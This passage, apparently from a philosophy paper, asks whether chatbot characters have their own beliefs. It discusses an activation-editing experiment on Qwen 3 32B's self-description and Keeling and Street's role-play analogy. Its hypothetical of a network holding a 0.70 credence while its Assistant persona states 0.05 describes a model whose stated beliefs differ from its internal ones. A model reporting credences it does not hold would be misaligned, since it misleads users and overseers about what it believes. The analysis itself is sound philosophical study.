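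A dispositionalist can accept this reply if the pattern includes bets, inferences and plans as well as answers. A representationalist will also ask what inside the network produces the pattern. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to claim consciousness. They altered the stored activations for the model's own earlier replies but left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a language model all ten times afterwards. This character evidently depended on internal states as well as the transcript, although the experiment didn't test its credence in any ordinary fact.

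Keeling and Street's reply makes it harder to say that the network and the character disagree. They describe Roberta, who plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons and Dragons. The Queen's supposed beliefs help the other player predict what she will do, but Keeling and Street deny that the Queen has a mind, because Roberta's own beliefs and her wish to keep up the game explain everything the Queen does. They credit chatbot characters with minds partly because they think the network has no coherent psychology that could explain the character's behavior in the same way.

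Suppose an experimenter found that the network relied on a stable credence of 0.70 in p to produce the Assistant's denials. By Keeling and Street's standard, the Assistant would be like the Queen, and its 0.05 would be part of the performance. If the network had no such credence, the 0.05 could be the Assistant's own. Interpretationists will therefore seldom have reason to accept both numbers as credences. A representationalist could accept both if the network contained two states, one at 0.70 that guided its predictions in general and one at 0.05 that guided only the Assistant's inferences and choices.
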